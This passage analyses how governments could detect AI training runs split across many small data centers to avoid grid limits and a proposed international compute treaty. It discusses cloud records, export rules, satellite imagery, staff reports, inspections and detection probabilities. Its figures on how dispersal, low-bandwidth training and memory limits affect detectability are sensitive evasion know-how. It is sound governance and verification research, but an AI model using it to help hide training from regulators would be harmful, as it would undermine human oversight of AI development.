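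Seferis and Fist acknowledge that the method is weakest when parallel jobs exchange very little data. They considered this unlikely for frontier models, partly because the experiments they cite cut communication about 500-fold and used models of at most a billion parameters. Training for Covenant-72B has since cut communication more than 4,000-fold by combining infrequent updates with heavy compression.

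The threshold for data exchange therefore has to be very low. In the trillion-parameter example, sending one full gradient every 5 seconds for 100 days transfers about 3.5 million terabytes. Seferis and Fist would set the threshold a "few orders of magnitude" below such a figure. Exchanging updates every 50 steps and compressing them 73-fold reduces the traffic to about 950 terabytes. That would fall below a threshold set at one thousandth of the original amount but exceed one set at a ten-thousandth. The lower threshold would also link more jobs unrelated to training.

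Kryś and colleagues are less optimistic, and say that detecting parallel jobs "will be challenging without information sharing" between cloud providers. Seferis and Fist assume that this sharing takes place, which accounts for some of the difference, but they acknowledge that it is only partly in place and that the main obstacle is political. Kryś and colleagues add that work on customer checks and workload monitoring is progressing too slowly. The United States moved backward on customer checks in January 2025, when the government revoked a 2023 executive order that required providers to verify the identity of foreign customers.

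According to Ansari, classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model when the customer wasn't trying to hide it. Nobody has systematically tested them against customers who are trying to hide it, and their accuracy falls when training is spread across providers. Cloud records don't cover computing that a developer does on its own chips.

Another weakness is that the method searches one customer's jobs at a time, so two subsidiaries of the same company look unrelated unless the providers trace both to their parent. A verifier matching grid requests has the same problem. A cloud rule would need to cover the ultimate owner as well as the name on the account.

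### The November 2026 rule on remote access

A new US export rule does depend on ultimate ownership. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, extended its controls to some remote uses of advanced chips. The bureau says this is meant to prevent companies from getting around existing restrictions by using data centers in third countries (BIS, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule controls chips in data centers that provide "significant" computing to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, including China.

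Data center operators therefore have a reason to find out who ultimately owns a customer, which would help a verifier connect accounts under different names. But it is unclear whether the rule adds up a customer's computing across several sites, because BIS's announcement gives neither a threshold for "significant" nor a method of counting. Several modest contracts could all fall below the threshold if it applies to each data center separately. Applying it to the customer's total would require operators to know what the customer rents elsewhere.

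The rule could also improve records of chip sales. According to Morrison Foerster, it adds licence requirements for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Qualifying buyers with US headquarters don't need a licence, but the exporter has to report the transaction.

### Fibre routes and internet traffic

A dedicated fibre link is strong evidence that two sites are related, because it physically connects them and somebody has to pay for it. A ring of fourteen sites has fourteen such links. New cable requires construction permits, and a company that leases existing cable signs a contract with its owner. Kryś and colleagues note that the United States has vast amounts of unused fibre, so a project might lay very little new cable. In that case the leases would be the best record, but an investigator would need a legal right to see them.

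A fibre link between two sites is a good reason for a verifier to ask what they do together, but it doesn't prove that they train a model together, since companies also connect data centers to move files and keep services running. The absence of a link proves little because low-communication training can use ordinary commercial connections.

Monitoring ordinary internet traffic is much less promising. Rahman rates its effectiveness "very low" against both private developers and governments. Most traffic is encrypted, so an observer can measure how much data moves and where it goes but can't read it. In Rahman's simulations, very small sites need less than 40 megabits per second each for a run above 10^25 FLOP, a rate that many home internet connections can match.

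That rating may be too pessimistic for the much larger sites in a project divided to avoid grid limits. In the trillion-parameter example, each site must upload about 900 megabits per second, more than twenty times as much. That is still a modest rate for a data center, so looking for such traffic wouldn't be a good way to search a whole country, but it could help confirm a connection between two sites that investigators already suspect. Barnett also suggests internet providers could look for suspicious transfers, but warns that a competent adversary might defeat this.

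### Satellite images and permits

Small data centers are still large buildings. Epoch AI identifies AI data centers in satellite images by a combination of three features: cooling equipment outside or on the roof, rows of backup generators, and a nearby substation. It then estimates the power of the computing equipment from the cooling:

IT power = capacity of one cooling unit × number of units ÷ an allowance for other heat

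Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two large fans, at a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska. Its model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure in a permit document. Most estimates are less precise. Epoch AI's analysis suggests that 80% of its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

Images can sometimes connect a site to its owner. After a news report mentioned Amazon data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI searched images of the county and found new buildings on a large area of cleared land. It identified them as Amazon's because they matched a data center it had already studied in Indiana. Similar buildings are weaker evidence when several companies hire the same designer, and a company that rents existing buildings may have no recognizable style.

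Permits can supply some of the missing information. Data centers normally need an air quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application may give the owner, the address and the planned number of buildings. Current law already produces these records, and many local governments put them online. But the permit may name a landlord or a company created for one site. Epoch AI often can't tell who uses a data center, even when it knows the building well, because rental agreements between cloud companies and AI developers are often secret.

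Epoch AI's database gives a rough idea of how much the public evidence misses. Epoch AI estimated that the 86 sites it covered in September 2026 had 44% of the world's AI computing. By December 3 the estimate had risen to 46%, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. Small data centers account for only part of the missing share, because the database also covers other countries less well than the United States and mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024. Epoch AI gives priority to the largest sites, but it warns that the many sites below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of computing.

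A later count by Epoch AI lists 99 sites totaling 20.4 GW, an average of about 206 MW each. If those sites have 46% of the world's AI computing, and the rest uses the same power per unit of computing, the database is missing about 24 GW. Across the confidence interval for that share, the gap ranges from about 5 GW to 48 GW. A 1,000 MW project would be a small part of the gap over most of that range, so its absence from the database would be almost no evidence of whether it exists.

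Epoch AI estimates its coverage by comparing the computing at known sites with the total from its data on chip sales. A government could use the same comparison to look for hidden projects, since sold chips that aren't at known sites must be somewhere else. The uncertainty in public figures is many times larger than such a project, so they can't reveal one. A registry of chip serial numbers and declared locations could make the comparison useful.

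Intelligence agencies have better images and more legal powers than a research group. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) think agencies can probably locate data centers with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents. A site just under 75 MW has about 69,000, and one just under 20 MW has about 18,500. Only sites of about 10 MW or less would fall below that size. The estimate is an informed guess, but it suggests that agencies could find most buildings in a project divided to avoid American grid limits, although working out which ones belonged together would be harder.

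### Staff reports and inspections

Every additional site needs people to install and maintain equipment, and any of them could tell the authorities. Rahman therefore considers staff reports well suited to detecting dispersed projects. A technician may know about only one building, but a purchasing manager or network engineer may know about several. This approach needs no new chips and can start immediately.

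Rewards for such reports exist in other fields. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects to people who expose financial violations, and the law protects them from retaliation. The Senate has passed a bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, that would create a similar program for violations of chip export rules. Rahman proposes a parallel program for unauthorized training runs. That program would do little against a government's own project, because employees there might face severe punishment and have no safe way to contact foreign authorities.

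Inspections provide the most direct evidence of what a site contains. Ansari considers them possible with existing technology, but they take a lot of work and can't provide continuous coverage. Rahman cites the short-notice inspections, 18 a year, that the United States and Russia carried out at each other's nuclear facilities from 2011 to 2022.

Suppose inspectors choose 18 of 400 data centers at random each year. If 14 of the 400 belong to one project, the chance that inspectors visit at least one of them in a year is about 48%. If 51 belong to it, the chance is about 92%. But a visit that only confirms the presence of AI chips wouldn't expose a project that looks like an ordinary cloud business. Inspectors would also need to examine the network connections and find out what the chips were doing. Choosing sites based on leads from staff, grid records or purchases would make each visit more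 productive than choosing them at random.

### A treaty that registers clusters above 16 H100-equivalents

All these sources would be stronger if owners had to register much smaller groups of chips. Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, as Rahman does, propose this as part of an international agreement led by the United States and China. The agreement is meant to stop developers from building AI much smarter than humans until they can do so safely. It would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22 FLOP. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for this doesn't yet exist.

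Under their original definition, a "covered chip cluster" was any set of AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s. Chips count as a networked cluster if any of these conditions is true:

- They are in the same place.
- The connections between their servers have a total bandwidth above 25 gigabits per second.
- They are networked to work on the same task.

The last condition makes this definition much better than the grid rules at counting dispersed projects. Fourteen sites that train one model together count as a single cluster, even if they are in different countries and connected by slow links. In practice, each site would need to register even if counted separately, because one GB200 rack is about ten times the limit of 16 H100-equivalents. That limit corresponds to only about 17 kilowatts of site power at the rate used earlier, so a 1,000 MW project would need about 58,000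 locations to keep each one within it.

Countries would have 120 days to move their covered clusters into declared facilities and submit a register listing the locations, the types and numbers of chips, their connections and, where available, their serial numbers. They would have to update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. The draft also bans structuring, which means breaking up a cluster to take it outside the definition. Even if dispersal is otherwise lawful, a country may not keep its chips in so many places that monitoring becomes infeasible.

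The proposed limit of 16 H100s is a compromise, since a lower one would make secret training harder but would affect more people and be harder to enforce. At realistic but optimistic efficiency, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. They cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Scher and colleagues expect data centers with 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to find, are unsure about those with 1,000, and think searches could become quite difficult below 100, a range that includes the proposed limit.

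The original definition prohibited secret networks of small clusters, but low-communication training exposed a weakness in it. An inspector who found one cluster might be unable to prove that it belonged to a network. The definition also counted only computing speed, and some chips have more than three times as much memory as H100s for the same speed. A cluster within the limit could therefore hold a much larger model than Scher and colleagues had intended.

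In April 2026, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* announced an amendment that also requires a cluster to be registered if its chips together have more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s with 80 gigabytes each. Rahman estimates that this reduces the largest model one unregistered cluster can hold from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion. An evader would need about five times as many clusters to produce an equally good model.

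MIRI said in April that the amendment nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model, while Rahman later estimated in a paper that it adds roughly 50% for a run of 10^25 FLOP. The difference in run size may explain some of the gap. Rahman expects the amendment to help mainly by forcing an evader to buy more hardware, hire more staff and use more buildings, all of which other investigators could notice.

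### MIRI's ratings

Rahman rates six countermeasures by how well they would work against private developers and governments, and by the burden they would place on everyone else. The ratings apply to networks of clusters with at most 16 H100-equivalents each, which are much harder to target than fourteen sites of about 71 MW each.

| Countermeasure | Against private developers | Against governments | Burden on others | Recommended? |
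|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on internet bandwidth | High | Low | Extreme | No |
| Monitoring by internet providers | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Programs for staff reports | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| 1,280-gigabyte memory limit | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |

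The ratings are one researcher's judgment and don't come from trials. MIRI also has an interest in showing that an agreement like the one it proposed could work, but the same research found a significant gap in that proposal, which makes the analysis more credible. No measure rates higher than medium against a government, and Rahman's case for detection depends on combining several. A registry, for instance, limits the supply of untracked chips even if no employee speaks up.

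The ratings for registries and inspections may be too low for a project that only divides its load to avoid grid limits. Its sites would be thousands of times larger than the clusters in Rahman's scenario, and there would be far fewer of them to check. But no law comparable to the treaty makes owning those chips suspicious today, so investigators would need some other reason to ask about them.

### The chance of finding one site and then the rest

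Suppose each site has a 1% chance of being discovered in a year, and finding one doesn't change the chance of finding another. The chance that all 14 sites remain hidden for the year is 0.99^14, or 87%, so investigators have a 13% chance of finding at least one. With 51 sites, that chance rises to 40%.

The 1% is invented, but the calculation shows how much the number of sites matters. The table also includes totals of 25 and 130 sites, which the project might need to make up for losses from slow links. In the last column, half of each site's annual risk comes from a single event that would expose the whole project, such as a report from a manager who knows every site.

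| Sites | At least one found in a year | At least one found in two years | At least one found in a year, with half the risk shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 13% | 25% | 7% |
| 25 | 22% | 39% | 12% |
| 51 | 40% | 64% | 23% |
| 130 | 73% | 93% | 48% |

Shared risk lowers the chance of finding at least one site, because one event replaces many separate opportunities, but it makes finding all of them much more likely. The chance of finding all fourteen in the same year is practically zero if the sites are independent, but at least 0.5% in the last column. Real projects probably have a good deal of shared risk, since their sites may depend on the same lender, chip supplier or network team.

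Finding the first site can also change the risk that the others are found. Investigators then know which equipment, companies and people to look for, so the chance of finding another in the following months should be well above 1%. The developer may react, for instance by closing sites, which could destroy evidence but also attract attention.

Smaller sites use less power and probably attract less notice, so the chance of discovery per site may fall below 1% as the number of sites grows. If it falls to about 0.28% for each of 51 sites, the project as a whole is about as likely to be noticed as one with 14 sites at 1% each. Adding sites therefore raises the overall risk only if the risk per site falls more slowly than the number of sites rises. That is likely for reports by staff, because even a small site needs workers, but much less certain for satellite images.

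Finding one site doesn't necessarily expose the others. MIRI notes that the operator could deny doing anything prohibited, and that an inspection might not find evidence of the wider network. If only one discovery in three led investigators to the rest, the annual chance of exposing the whole project would be about 5% with 14 independent sites and 16% with 51. Some training methods also keep working when a site drops out, so closing one wouldn't necessarily stop the training run. Rahman therefore recommends that inspectors visit all the suspected sites in a coordinated operation.

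A single site from the fourteen-site project would have about 26,000 GB200 chips, enough to exceed both the European and the Californian compute thresholds on its own. Even without proof of a second site, a regulator could ask who supplied the chips, who paid for them and what they were being used to train.
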